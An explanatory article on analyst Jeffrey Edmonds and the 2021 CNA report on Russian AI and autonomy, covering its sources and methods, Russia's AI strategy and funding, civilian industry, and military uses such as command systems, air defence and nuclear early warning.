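# Jeffrey Edmonds on Russian Military AI and Autonomy

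## Who Jeffrey Edmonds is and how CNA studied Russian AI

Jeffrey Edmonds is an American analyst of Russia and its armed forces at CNA, a not-for-profit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia. He was previously the director for Russia on the National Security Council, the White House staff that advises the president on foreign and military policy. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) is a survey of nearly 250 pages covering what Russia was doing with artificial intelligence (AI), from school courses to nuclear weapons. Edmonds is the first of its eight authors. The second, Samuel Bendett, is an adviser to CNA's Russia Studies Program who writes mostly about AI and military robotics. The two later wrote three shorter papers on Russian uncrewed vehicles in Ukraine, and the first, *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict* (2022),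 came out in the month of the Russian invasion.

The 2021 report uses public material, most of it Russian, so its value depends a good deal on how the team collected that material and how sceptically they read it.

### Edmonds's career

Edmonds graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point and holds master's degrees in religious studies from Boston University and public administration from Harvard. According to his profile at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank separate from CNA, he has served 28 years in the Army, on active duty and in the reserves, with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. An older Wilson Center profile lists 22 years, presumably his total at the time.

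Edmonds was a military analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, covering subjects from insurgencies in South Asia to the armed forces of Eurasia. He then moved to the National Security Council, where he was lead director for a review of US policy towards Russia that produced a strategy the president approved. During the 2017 presidential transition, he was acting senior director for Russia. He later joined CNA as a senior research scientist.

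He later returned to government as senior adviser to the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs. The job covered Russia, the war in Ukraine, NATO, the rest of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. As of March 2026, he was a senior analyst at CNA, an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and the founder of True North Policy, a small geopolitical consultancy.

Little in this record is technical. The Wilson Center listed his research subjects as the Russian military, foreign policy, Russian perceptions of threat, and information and cyber operations. He came to AI as a Russia specialist, and the 2021 report has a similar emphasis. It explains at length why Russian officers want a technology but makes much more cautious claims about whether the technology works.

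### CNA, the JAIC and the commission

CNA's initials come from its older name, the Center for Naval Analyses. In *AI and Autonomy in Russia*, the Naval Postgraduate School describes CNA as a federally funded research and development centre sponsored by the Navy. Such centres are private bodies that do research for the US government under long-term contracts. CNA's analysts work for the Navy, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military's regional commands and the intelligence agencies.

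CNA did the Russian AI project for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office the Pentagon set up in 2018 to speed the use of AI across the US armed forces. The year-long project produced a newsletter and then the report, both under the same Navy contract. CNA named the JAIC and the Navy Department as the sponsor on the newsletters' documentation forms. It presented the report as its own best opinion, not necessarily the sponsor's, and the Pentagon allowed its public release without restriction.

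CNA states on its project page for the report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, that its researchers worked closely with the JAIC. An office that promotes military AI has some interest in hearing about a formidable rival. But Edmonds and his colleagues placed Russia behind the larger players in AI and expected its shortage of trained people to last for some time, which hardly serves that interest.

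### What "AI" and "autonomy" mean here

Nocetti (2020), in a study of AI in Russia for the French institute Ifri, noted that AI had no commonly accepted definition. He therefore used an old one from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, which describes AI as programs that take on tasks people still do better because those tasks require high-level mental processes such as perceptual learning, memory organisation and critical reasoning.

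Russian military writers also use two loosely defined terms, "digitization" and "intellectualization." Edmonds and colleagues explain digitization as the spread of information technology through the armed forces. Intellectualization is roughly the spread of AI that can perform creative functions people usually reserve for themselves, but a 2008 account used the word for something simpler, databases that human experts fill in advance. The Russian government has not officially defined either term, so a Russian announcement of an "intellectual" weapon can refer to a neural network or to much older software.

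Autonomy is the degree to which a machine can sense, decide and act without a human directing each step. An uncrewed system is an air, ground or sea vehicle with nobody aboard, and it may have a great deal of autonomy or none. CNA's newsletter describes two Russian ground vehicles that differ in autonomy. The Uran-6 clears mines and depends on an operator, who steers it by remote control from up to 800 metres away. The Russian defence ministry has tested a supply vehicle that carries ammunition forward and wounded soldiers back. The ministry says the vehicle finds its own way across the terrain and around obstacles once a human has approved the final decisions.

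Many machines fall in between. CNA reported in issue 20 of *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021) that a Russian company described Teledroid, a robot for work in space, as mainly remote-controlled, with full autonomy as a secondary function. The arms maker Almaz-Antey announced a light drone that can fly without contact with its operator by following a preloaded route, which takes very little decision-making. Plenty of military AI doesn't involve a vehicle at all. One early newsletter item was about software that predicts how an engine for the Yak-130 training jet will perform, so the factory can run fewer real tests.

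### The newsletter

CNA's team began with a biweekly digest of Russian news. The earliest issue in the public archive is number 5, of 1 July 2020, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), which refers readers back to issues 3 and 4. At two-week intervals, the first issue would have appeared in early May 2020. The series slowed around the time of the final report, with only two issues between number 20, of 16 February 2021, and number 23, of 8 October. It resumed under a broader title, as CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), and returned to a biweekly schedule in 2022. It is unclear when the series ended. CNA's list of *Newsletters* still describes it as biweekly, but the latest issue found is number 45, of 7 September 2022.

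CNA credited only the Russia Studies Program on the newsletter's covers. The forms for issues 5 and 11 also include, in brackets, the name of Anya Fink, a research analyst and later a co-author of the report. Edmonds is not named on the covers or those forms, but CNA listed him first among three contacts for the whole project, ahead of Bendett and Fink. An earlier copy of CNA's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, lists ten related articles and talks. Six are by Bendett and one is by Edmonds, a piece on Russia and China for the website War on the Rocks. Edmonds evidently had a leading part in the project, but no particular newsletter item can be attributed to him.

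Each issue sorted its items under fixed headings: government and law, the military, companies, education, and a longer "spotlight" on one organisation or weapon. Later issues added a heading for international cooperation. Military items were a small share. They made up two of the fourteen items in issue 5, which also covered a proposed AI tax, the withdrawal of a bill on big data and a programming school's course on neural networks. The analysts summarised Russian-language reports, listed these sources under each item and, in the early issues, added a paragraph of commentary.

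Those comments, and asides in the later issues, are the best evidence of how critically the team read. When a Russian government project set "strong AI" as a research goal, the analysts wrote in issue 11 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) that this seemed overly ambitious if it meant AI equal to human intelligence, and that the drafters may have meant something less. When the Russian space agency announced research into autonomous robots to guard its facilities, CNA concluded from the price, 564,500 rubles (about $7,500), that this was an exploratory study and that no robot was yet in development. Almaz-Antey boasted that its light drone was 90% Russian, and the analysts noted in issue 45 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) that the company had not described the other 10%. In these checks, the analysts examined the plausibility and wording of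 what Russians had published, and they did not visit factories or test ranges.

#### One issue: 21 February 2022

Issue 32 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) appeared three days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The first of its roughly twenty items, from the newspaper *Izvestia*, was about Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that was the main author of Russia's national AI strategy. Under threat of American sanctions, Sberbank had rehearsed a sudden loss of foreign software and electronics, including products from Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Intel. The bank did not disclose the results. Experts who spoke to the newspaper expected hardware to be the worse problem, because Russia could not manufacture enough of its own.

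The military pages covered the plans of the drone maker Kronstadt, which had already delivered a combat drone, the Orion, to the Russian forces. Kronstadt promised a first flight in May 2022 for a longer-range successor, Sirius, with mass production possible in 2023, and a test flight in 2024 for a radar-patrol drone, Helios. It also said that it used no high-tech imports. The analysts attributed that claim to the company's press releases without comment, although the Sberbank story about a page earlier gave reason to doubt that any Russian manufacturer could easily do without foreign electronics.

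CNA's analysts were more critical when they discussed the KUB, a loitering munition from the Kalashnikov company. A loitering munition circles over an area until it has a target, then destroys itself by striking it. Kalashnikov had just received permission to export the KUB and said it had succeeded in combat in Syria. The analysts added that the Russian military, which had first claim on the weapon, had not yet received it.

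The issue's spotlight was on the ground-vehicle tests at Alabino, near Moscow, where the defence ministry tried out the supply vehicle described above. A second, armoured vehicle was also there. It was built for reconnaissance and could blow itself up to clear mines and obstacles. The ministry had not named the manufacturer. The most important question was whether the supply vehicle could navigate by itself. The analysts wrote that it "allegedly" could, and nothing in the public record let them say more. The rest of the issue covers civilian topics: automated freight locomotives, a speech by Putin on the teaching of mathematics, and a neural network that finds beetle damage in forests.

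An archive of such issues records what Russian ministries and firms announced, promised and worried about, and when. It is much weaker evidence of what they could do, because most claims about performance came from the people selling or ordering the equipment.

### From the newsletter to the 2021 report

By the spring of 2021 the team had produced more than twenty issues of its newsletter. Edmonds and colleagues write that the newsletters helped them map Russia's AI organisations, work out how the public, private and military ones were related, and see where they needed to do more research. For the report they then studied laws, official statements, product brochures, military journals and conference proceedings. The report opens with a chapter on Russian power in general, for readers who know AI better than Russia. The next chapters cover government policy, the network of AI organisations,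 education, the private sector, the military and foreign cooperation. The military chapter is by far the longest, at about 75 pages, and an appendix lists Russian weapons and other systems connected to AI or autonomy.

The sources differ by chapter. The chapter on government relies heavily on official documents, which are plentiful on that subject. Part of the opening chapter comes from an earlier CNA paper on Russian state capacity. The private-sector chapter cites the *Financial Times*, the *Moscow Times* and Western scholarship on corruption as well as Russian sources, and the military chapter relies more on Russian news reports.

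The footnotes to that chapter show how narrow its sources could be. Many of the accounts of exercises and air-defence systems come from a handful of reporters at *Izvestia*, a newspaper friendly to the government, who depended on what the defence ministry chose to tell them. For military theory, the chapter repeatedly cites a single January 2021 article by three colonels in *Military Thought*, the journal of the Russian General Staff. The article is good evidence that these ideas were circulating among officers, but it cannot establish how many officers shared them.

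The authors acknowledge that many of the people who speak and write about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand it, and that the report is not a technical review. To guard against such misunderstandings, they consulted CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence about what some of the Russian claims amounted to. They also use technical knowledge to correct a Russian article, which had suggested that Poseidon, a nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed underwater drone, needs complex algorithms to follow the sea floor. Citing a standard AI textbook, they reply that robots have planned their own paths for years, and that crossing an ocean is fairly simple unless the vehicle stays very close to the bottom.

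CNA presents the report as the first major piece of US research on Russia's AI and autonomy efforts. Artiom Hildebrandt (2021), a researcher with posts at Bonn and Kiel, reviewed it in the German journal *SIRIUS* under the report's own title. He called it a comprehensive overview based almost entirely on freely available Russian sources. He highlighted the leading role of state companies in Russian AI and thought the report focused mainly on military aims despite its many civilian examples. He also pointed out that the Russian leadership does not usually disclose how far its AI-supported weapons have come, so the researchers had limited information, and the many systems they could present were early-generation ones.

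Hildebrandt's review is more a summary than a critique, but it goes beyond the report on one point. Hildebrandt writes that networks of AI-supported systems are meant to replace humans almost completely at the tactical, operational and strategic levels of war. Edmonds and his colleagues report that some Russian writers speculate about full replacement, but only at the tactical level and the level just above it. They found that the prevalent view among Russian officers and officials was that a human operator should stay involved in the decision.

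## Russia's AI strategy, its civilian sector and its place in great-power competition

### The plans of 2018 to 2020

Russia's AI policy started in a military setting. Edmonds and colleagues trace the government's first AI proposal to a March 2018 conference held by the defence ministry, the science ministry and the Russian Academy of Sciences. The conference produced ten recommendations, including a training system for AI specialists and a consortium to unite the government's work on AI and big data. Edmonds and colleagues note that none of the recommendations mentioned private companies.

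Civilian planning began two months later, when Putin issued a decree on national development goals for 2024. One goal was to move the economy onto digital technology, and in December 2018 the government approved the Digital Economy programme to pursue it. The programme paid for networks, information security, online public services, training and legal reform. It was meant to raise spending on the digital economy from 1.9% of GDP in 2018 to 5.1% in 2024, counting all sources. AI became a separate part of the programme only in 2020.

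Two documents specifically about AI, a roadmap and a national strategy, appeared in October 2019. The roadmap divides AI into fields such as computer vision and speech recognition and estimates what each would cost to develop. The strategy, which runs to 2030, gives no funding figures, but it contains the first definition of AI in Russian law. It defines AI as a set of technologies that imitates human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and that does specific tasks at least about as well as a person. The military's term "intellectualization" still had no legal definition.

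The AI federal project of August 2020 added a budget, performance targets and a schedule to the strategy's goals.

The government also loosened the law through "regulatory sandboxes", which let approved organisations test a technology even where existing rules forbid it. A five-year sandbox for AI opened in Moscow on 1 July 2020. A three-year national sandbox covering more kinds of technology followed in January 2021. An applicant needs approval from the economic development ministry and then from the ministry for its own industry. The first projects chosen included robotic hotels, cargo drones and commercial self-driving cars. Firms under foreign control cannot apply to the AI sandbox.

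The Moscow law also let developers use anonymised health records without the patient's written consent. Russian experts warned that people would lose control of their data and that nobody can repair the damage once biometric data leaks. The share of Russians who told pollsters they had a negative attitude to AI rose from 12% in January 2020 to 20% in July.

### Why a bank wrote the strategy

Sberbank, now called Sber, drafted the roadmap, the national strategy and the federal project. Edmonds and colleagues give several reasons for this odd arrangement. Sber had invested early in AI and data processing to make its banking more efficient, and Russians saw it as a rare case of a feeble Soviet-era bureaucracy that had modernised. Its chief executive, German Gref, is also a longtime ally of Putin.

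The obvious alternative was Yandex, the search company and Russia's largest technology firm. But Yandex was private, and Putin had suggested that Americans helped found it. In 2019 it accepted a restructuring that gave a group linked to the Kremlin a veto over major decisions. Yandex could still comment on the government's plans through an industry alliance, but the government preferred to give the leading role to companies it controlled. It assigned 5G networks, blockchain and the internet of things to the arms conglomerate Rostec, and quantum computing to the nuclear corporation Rosatom.

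Sber therefore advised the state on how much AI the country needed while developing its own AI products. The CNA team cites a February 2020 *Vedomosti* headline that put the bank's expected earnings from AI at 450 billion rubles. Putin seems to have had some doubts about the bank's ambitions. In December 2020 he told Gref to remember that Sber was first of all a bank.

### What happened to the 392 billion rubles

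The roadmap put the cost of developing AI through 2024 at 392 billion rubles, or roughly $5.5 billion. The state budget was to supply 57 billion rubles, about 15% of the total. The plans became much smaller within a year.

| Date | Plan | Total (billion rubles) | State budget's share (billion rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Roadmap | 392 | 57 |
| August 2020 | Federal project, as approved | about 36 | 22.5 |
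| December 2020 | Federal project, as described to Putin | 86.5 | 24.6 |

The comparison is a little loose, because the roadmap also covers "neurotechnologies", but Edmonds and colleagues make it themselves. The August figure was already a steep cut from an initial proposal of 128.4 billion. The rise in December came almost entirely from Sber, which was to contribute 55 billion, more than twice as much as the federal budget. (The two shares add up to 79.6 billion. The report does not explain the other 6.9 billion.)

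The roadmap's total was never very plausible, because it required 335 billion rubles from outside the budget by 2024. Private investment in Russian AI was $172.5 million in 2019, or about 12 billion rubles, and the research firm IDC expected it to grow by around 23%. Growth at that rate every year would have brought in only about 120 billion rubles from 2020 to 2024. State-owned companies would have had to fill the gap. The sum eventually raised was far smaller, and one state-owned company supplied most of it.

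The Digital Economy programme was also slow to spend its money. By the end of 2019 it had spent 53.6% of its budget, the worst record of any national project, and in the first nine months of 2020 it spent 20.6% of that year's allocation. Russian commentators blamed poor management and the lack of an overall concept. The pandemic and a fall in oil prices followed, and in July 2020 Putin moved the deadline for the national goals from 2024 to 2030, saying that Russia had to "proceed from reality". In September the newspaper *Kommersant* reported a plan to raise the programme's budget to almost 2 trillion rubles, while according to other reports the draft state budget would cut it to 92 billion. Parliament settled on 550 billion in December.

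Elsewhere in their report, Edmonds and his colleagues warn against converting Russian budgets into dollars at market rates, because wages and materials cost less in Russia. Adjusting for this, they estimate Russian military spending at $150–180 billion, rather than the usual $60 billion. They say the adjustment works best for projects that need no imported technology. It is therefore much less useful for AI, because Russian AI runs on foreign chips.

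### The civilian sector and its weaknesses

The CNA team found Russia's civilian AI industry in 2021 surprisingly vigorous for its size. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), the country's main academic centre for AI, counted around 400 companies using the technology. The largest groups worked on computer vision and business analytics, followed by language processing and healthcare. One company, Cognitive Pilot, was selling self-driving systems for farm machinery.

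The state was often the main customer. Moscow had more than 100,000 surveillance cameras, and the startup NtechLab supplied the city with facial recognition software, first for police investigations and then to enforce quarantine. Edmonds and colleagues expected the authorities to use the system for counterespionage and political surveillance. Before they published, journalists had reported that police were using facial recognition against people protesting for the release of opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

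State money also shaped the supply of AI. State-owned firms did the vast majority of research and development, and the report's authors thought the lack of competition would slow these firms down. They also cite the Gaidar Institute, a Russian economic research centre, which feared that subsidised companies would pursue grants instead of becoming more efficient. Large companies were already better at obtaining support, with 72% using it against 42% of small businesses. Among startups, 39% were disappointed with the state's support. Private capital was a poor substitute. MIPT estimated that Russia had about 2% of the world's AI startups, in line with its share of the world economy, but only 0.3% of the investment.

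Edmonds made the same criticism himself when Tadjdeh (2021) interviewed him and Bendett for *National Defense Magazine* after the report came out. Her article, *Algorithmic Warfare*, which the American Security Council Foundation reposted in full, paraphrases Edmonds as saying that the leading companies in Russian AI are state-sponsored and that the private sector lacks an environment that encourages risk-taking and entrepreneurship. Bendett compared Russia with the United States, where the government paid for early work on the internet and mobile communications and then let companies develop them. He said Russia had no high-tech private sector in that sense. He also thought that Skolkovo, the innovation centre the government launched in 2010 as an answer to Silicon Valley, had on the whole not become its equivalent.

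The shortage of people was just as serious. A Russian official estimated that the country lacked between 500,000 and 1 million IT workers. Gref said in 2019 that Russia had only about 6,000 to 6,500 AI developers, fewer than a single Microsoft laboratory had. Emigration made the shortage worse. Developers most likely left for better pay, since they earned about a quarter of an American developer's salary in Russia. The federal project was supposed to raise the number of AI specialists graduating each year from 650 to 4,241 by 2024. These counts depend heavily on who qualifies as a specialist. MIPT, for example, found 18,300 graduates in 2019 in fields relevant to AI, such as applied mathematics.

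The report gives hardware much less space, about a page, although it has since proved critical. It quotes a Foreign Policy Research Institute study on Russia's reliance on American, Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductors, which its own small electronics industry could not replace. Even Christofari, the supercomputer that Sber opened to Russian developers, was a joint project with the American chip designer Nvidia.

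### Huawei and Samsung

Foreign partners could have made up for some of this. Edmonds and colleagues found that China had become Russia's key partner in high technology, partly because American sanctions, tariffs and export controls gave both countries a reason to replace American products. The two governments had set up an annual innovation dialogue, technology parks and, in 2019, a $1 billion investment fund focused on AI research.

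Most of the commercial activity, however, came from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. It opened research institutes in Moscow and St Petersburg in 2017. In 2019 it bought the facial recognition technology of a Russian startup, Vocord, and hired most of its staff. The AI laboratory it opened at MIPT in 2020 was its tenth joint laboratory with a Russian institution. The universities gained funding and contact with a world-leading company, but Huawei gained access to Russian mathematicians and engineers, a drawback for a country already losing its specialists.

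Huawei's announcements also call for some caution. The company planned a Russian AI "ecosystem" of more than 100,000 developers by 2025, at least fifteen times the number Gref thought existed in 2019. It also promised to spend $800 million with Russian suppliers between 2020 and 2025. That is about the same amount per year as the $392 million it spent between 2017 and 2019, because the second period is twice as long.

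South Korea's role likewise depended on a single firm, Samsung, which opened an AI centre in Moscow in 2018. Samsung and Skoltech, a graduate institute at Skolkovo, developed software that turns one photograph of a face into a video. Samsung also offered courses in AI and other computing subjects at 34 universities, with more than 1,000 students enrolled.

The report calls the two companies exceptions. Sanctions could explain why no Western firm had a similar presence in Russia, but not why other Asian firms stayed away. The report favors a commercial explanation, that Russia was a fairly small market with no clear advantage over East Asia or the West as a source of talent.

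### The follower that turns AI into weapons

In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. After describing Russia's economy and record of innovation, Edmonds and colleagues conclude that Russia will not be that leader. They warn against both dismissing Russia as insignificant in AI and fearing that it will suddenly produce a technology that gives it a decisive advantage over the United States. They expect Russia to follow closely and benefit from other countries' advances, but to make no breakthroughs of its own.

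They argue that Russia could become a world leader in weaponizing AI without leading AI research, just as it became a leader in using the internet as a weapon despite contributing little to the research behind it.

For support, they quote at length from a podcast interview with Sergey Levine, a Russian-born AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Levine said he would be very surprised by a major breakthrough from a laboratory outside the scientific community, because almost every result is a small modification of earlier work and the ideas are "all in the air". He did not expect secret research to put anyone a year ahead. He also doubted that a state could win with a giant closed project, because it would struggle to attract and keep the best people. This is good evidence against a secret Russian breakthrough. It also supports the claim that Russia can follow closely, but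 only as long as the leaders keep publishing, and it doesn't show whether Russia is good at turning what it learns into weapons.

The internet comparison is the only support for that last point, but the authors name no Russian cyber operation and don't explain which skills would transfer. A footnote credits the analogy to Gregory Allen, then head of strategy and communications at the JAIC, the Pentagon office that commissioned the report. In July 2021 the JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, made the same comparison when discussing the report's findings with *National Defense Magazine*. Both versions trace back to the same office, so neither independently confirms the other.

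Hacking also differs from AI in the resources it needs. It takes skilled people, fairly ordinary computers and a network that somebody else has already built, whereas training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which other countries can refuse to sell.

### Russia's position in 2026

In an interview with Feshchuk (2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*), Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI development at Sber, put Russian models about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps twelve behind the best American ones. He argued that being a follower lets Russian developers spend far less. This is close to what Edmonds and his colleagues had predicted. Frolov was judging his own company's products, so his estimate may be generous.

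Frolov attributed the gap mainly to access to advanced chips, and Gref agrees. Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* reports that Gref told a technology conference in 2026 that Russia was about six months behind China and that he feared the lag would last. He said success now goes to those who can run many experiments at once, which takes a great deal of computing power.

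Others in the industry were gloomier. At a security conference in September, Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, agreed with Gref about how hard conditions were, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»: неравный доступ к вычислительным мощностям спровоцирует* (2026) reports that participants expected a lack of computing power to widen the gap. The shortage is largely political. Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), a Belarusian site's summary of a Reuters story, reports that sanctions have cut Russia off from Nvidia's advanced chips, that its supercomputers run on outdated processors and that it makes no advanced chips itself. The 2021 report treated this dependence on foreign chips as one problem among several,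 but Russia's AI executives now put it first.

Chinese models offer a partial way around the problem, because a company that downloads a finished model avoids the cost of training one and needs chips only to run and adapt it. Russian businesses are rapidly adopting Chinese models because they are cheap and work on domestic infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), which cites *Kommersant*. This is probably the best evidence for the follower argument, and the internet analogy fits rather well here, since Russia can again use something it did not build. However, Russia then depends on what Chinese companies choose to release.

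The most advanced American work is harder to follow. The leading US laboratories have stronger models than those they release, and outsiders can compare Russian models only with the released ones, so the real gap is probably more than Frolov's twelve months. Levine's assumption that ideas circulate freely is also less true now than when the CNA team quoted him.

None of this shows whether Russia is good at weaponizing AI. A country can be a year behind in chatbots and still build an effective drone, because the software that recognises a tank is much smaller than a leading language model. The war in Ukraine is a better test of Russia's military AI.

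In November 2026 Putin revised his 2017 remark and said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, according to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). He now says that what matters is how well people and autonomous systems work together. This view is convenient for a country that is behind, though not necessarily wrong. Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, quotes Putin proposing, on the basis of this view, to update the national AI strategy, which now runs to 2036, and to approve a national action plan.

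Edmonds and colleagues expected the Russian state's involvement in digital technology to grow, and a new AI law has put domestic models under state control, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). Moscow hopes to export the same approach. Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes Putin's other requests: more digitised data for training Russian models, a menu on every mobile device that lets users choose an AI model, including Russian ones, and legal limits on what AI agents may do without human control. He also wants new data centres and better power grids, which need very large investments, and proposed that the state and private investors pay for them together. As in 2019, the plan relies on substantial funding from outside the state budget.

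## What the 2021 report found about AI in Russia's armed forces

### Why Russian officers want AI

Edmonds and colleagues trace much of the Russian interest in military AI to a long-standing weakness in reconnaissance. The Soviet army could bring enormous firepower to a battle but had trouble seeing what was happening in it, and Russian reconnaissance was still poor when the country fought Georgia in 2008. Russian officers had also watched the United States win campaigns with sensors, networks and precision weapons, and concluded that the side that gathers and uses information faster has the advantage. Satellites, sensors and computer networks now produce more information than a military staff can read, and the officers hope software will sort it for them.

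They want similar help for individual crews. On the Su-35S fighter, a set of computers merges several streams of information, then helps the pilot find a target, turn towards it and prepare a weapon. Russian accounts say this system raised the aircraft's flights in Syria to ten a day by shortening preparation and tiring the pilots less.

Another aim is to keep soldiers out of danger. Viktor Bondarev, a former head of Russia's Aerospace Forces, argued in 2021 that the army could send robots wherever troops might walk into an ambush, since no one dies when a machine is lost. He also mentioned Russia's serious demographic problems.

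Russian officers studied the US campaigns in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan and came to expect a war with the United States to open with salvos of long-range missiles from aircraft and ships. Russia cannot strike back on the same scale, so it has invested heavily in air defence. The defenders would have to track many missiles at once, on different paths and at different speeds and heights, and hypersonic weapons would leave them even less time. Some Russian writers claim that only AI could respond quickly enough.

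In *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Nadibaidze (2022) found many of the same motives but paid more attention to prestige. She quotes Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, who described combat robots as a symbol of the armed forces' revival, a promising export and a signal that Russia can challenge American technology. If he is right, Moscow benefits from announcing a robot even when it is years from working.

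### Would a human stay in control?

In December 2020 Putin said that weapons with AI would probably determine the outcome of future battles, but that AI would never replace people. He said people had to keep ultimate control of these systems, which should be "faithful assistants". Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 with a weaker argument. He said that new technologies will not work without people because people create them, but people also create landmines, which go off without anyone operating them.

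Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, who heads the General Staff's military academy, wrote in January 2021 that, by contrast, a shift from human control towards greater autonomy was inevitable and Russia had to plan for it. He described a move from "robot control" to "setting tasks for the robot". In robot control, an operator steers the machine and fires its weapon. A commander setting a task might instead order the robot to hold a crossroads and leave it to work out how.

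Other Russian writers doubt that machines can take over a commander's work. Some argue that AI lacks enough training data to learn the inventive, high-risk decisions that good commanders make. Others worry about future systems that could set their own goals.

These positions overlap, because Zarudnitsky also leaves the choice of task to a person. Vitaly Davydov, deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state agency for experimental military technology, combined them in 2020 when he predicted that robots would gradually replace soldiers in combat, while a person would set their tasks and keep control of their actions. It is harder to settle what a robot may do on its own after it receives an order. If a robot holding a crossroads detects an armed man, for example, somebody must have decided beforehand whether it can fire without a person's approval. Edmonds and colleagues found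 that Russian military thinking did not make clear where human control would end and independent action by a machine would begin.

The Russian military encyclopedia describes a robotic system as one that can act both autonomously and with an operator, and it does not distinguish armed robots from unarmed ones. By contrast, a 2012 Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected.

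The Russian defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapons system, which Nadibaidze reproduces, includes uncrewed equipment under remote control and excludes munitions. Taken literally, it would count a remote-controlled tank as an autonomous weapon but not a loitering munition that finds its own target.

Edmonds and his colleagues think the Russian sense of inevitability comes largely from beliefs about what the United States and China intend. Those beliefs make the debate hard to settle inside Russia, because others can always tell an officer who wants to keep humans in control that the Americans will not.

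### The automated control system

The most developed use of AI that the CNA team describes is in command. Russia's automated control system is a family of software and networks that collect, process, store and pass on information for commanding troops and weapons. It is reportedly built around Akatsiya-M, which gives senior field commanders a live picture of the fighting. In outline, it works like this:

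1. A drone, radar or ship detects a target and sends the data to a shared network.
2. Software combines the report with information from other units.
3. A commander, with the software's help, chooses a weapon suited to the target.
4. The network passes the target's details to the unit that will fire.

Russian officers call such links between sensors and weapons "reconnaissance-fire" or "reconnaissance-strike" complexes, depending on the level of command. AI could speed up the second and third steps, but much of the benefit comes just from connecting units that previously could not share data.

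Two drills in 2019 show the system's progress. In the Caspian Sea, air, land and naval forces shared a single network. They entered targets into it as they found them, and the command chose a method of attack for each type of target. Press reports said the control system had "AI elements". In June, forces in Crimea practised defending against a sudden attack by 70 simulated cruise missiles. The system connected long-range S-400 and short-range Pantsir-S air defences with radar units, aircraft and the Black Sea Fleet.

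The drills are reasonable evidence that Russia was connecting its forces, but poor evidence that it was using AI, because human operators ran the system in Crimea. The defence ministry hoped that AI would later find targets and distribute missile strikes by itself. The account of the Crimean drill came from *Izvestia* and the officers in charge, and a rehearsed defence against simulated missiles is much easier than a real one.

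At the national level, the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow has collected reports on Russian forces and world events since December 2014. In December 2019, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said Russia had a system for predicting wars. Staff would enter details of past conflicts, such as how many ships, aircraft and missiles gathered before the attack on Yugoslavia, and the system would act as an "alarm clock" when a similar build-up appeared elsewhere. He said it would also recommend a response based on earlier mistakes.

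Edmonds and colleagues compare this system with KAIROS, a research project of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that tries to teach software to recognise complex events. They found little on how the Russian system coded past wars or learned from errors. Such a system also has few examples to learn from, because modern wars are few and differ greatly, and many military build-ups end without a war. Shoigu's description does not address this problem.

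Russia has since stopped giving priority to building a single command system for all its armed forces, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Russia instead applies AI selectively, where it helps on the battlefield.

### Air defence

Air defence suits automation because it leaves so little time to react. In another 2019 drill, software at a radar base monitored the airspace, matched each threat to a suitable air-defence unit and sent Russian aircraft the direction of the attack. The military was also developing software to analyse the terrain around a base and predict an attacking drone's probable route.

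The Pantsir system reportedly finds targets, ranks them by danger and recommends how to destroy them. *Izvestia* claimed in a headline that Pantsir could repel attacks without an operator, but Edmonds and colleagues call it semi-autonomous. If the software only recommends a shot, the crew still decides whether to fire, though a crew with only seconds to react may have little choice but to accept the recommendation.

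### Nuclear forces

Russian interest in AI for nuclear weapons begins with fear of an American first strike that would destroy much of Russia's arsenal and its command system. Russia would fire whatever was left, but American missile defences would stop enough of it to keep the damage at a level Washington could accept. If that were possible, the United States might have a reason to strike first. Edmonds and colleagues call Moscow's view of American capabilities "hyperbolic", but they think the fear is real and explains a good deal of Russian policy. One result is launch-on-warning, a posture in which Russia would fire its missiles before incoming ones could destroy them.

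AI could give leaders better warning and a little more time. In February 2021 the state news agency TASS reported that Russia would add AI to its early-warning radars to measure and assess incoming threats. No part of the system would "think" on its own. The three colonels writing in *Military Thought* also wanted AI to analyse the situation and people to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But AI could also threaten Russia's deterrent. Missiles on mobile launchers are the part most likely to survive a first strike, and better analysis of satellite images would make them easier to find.

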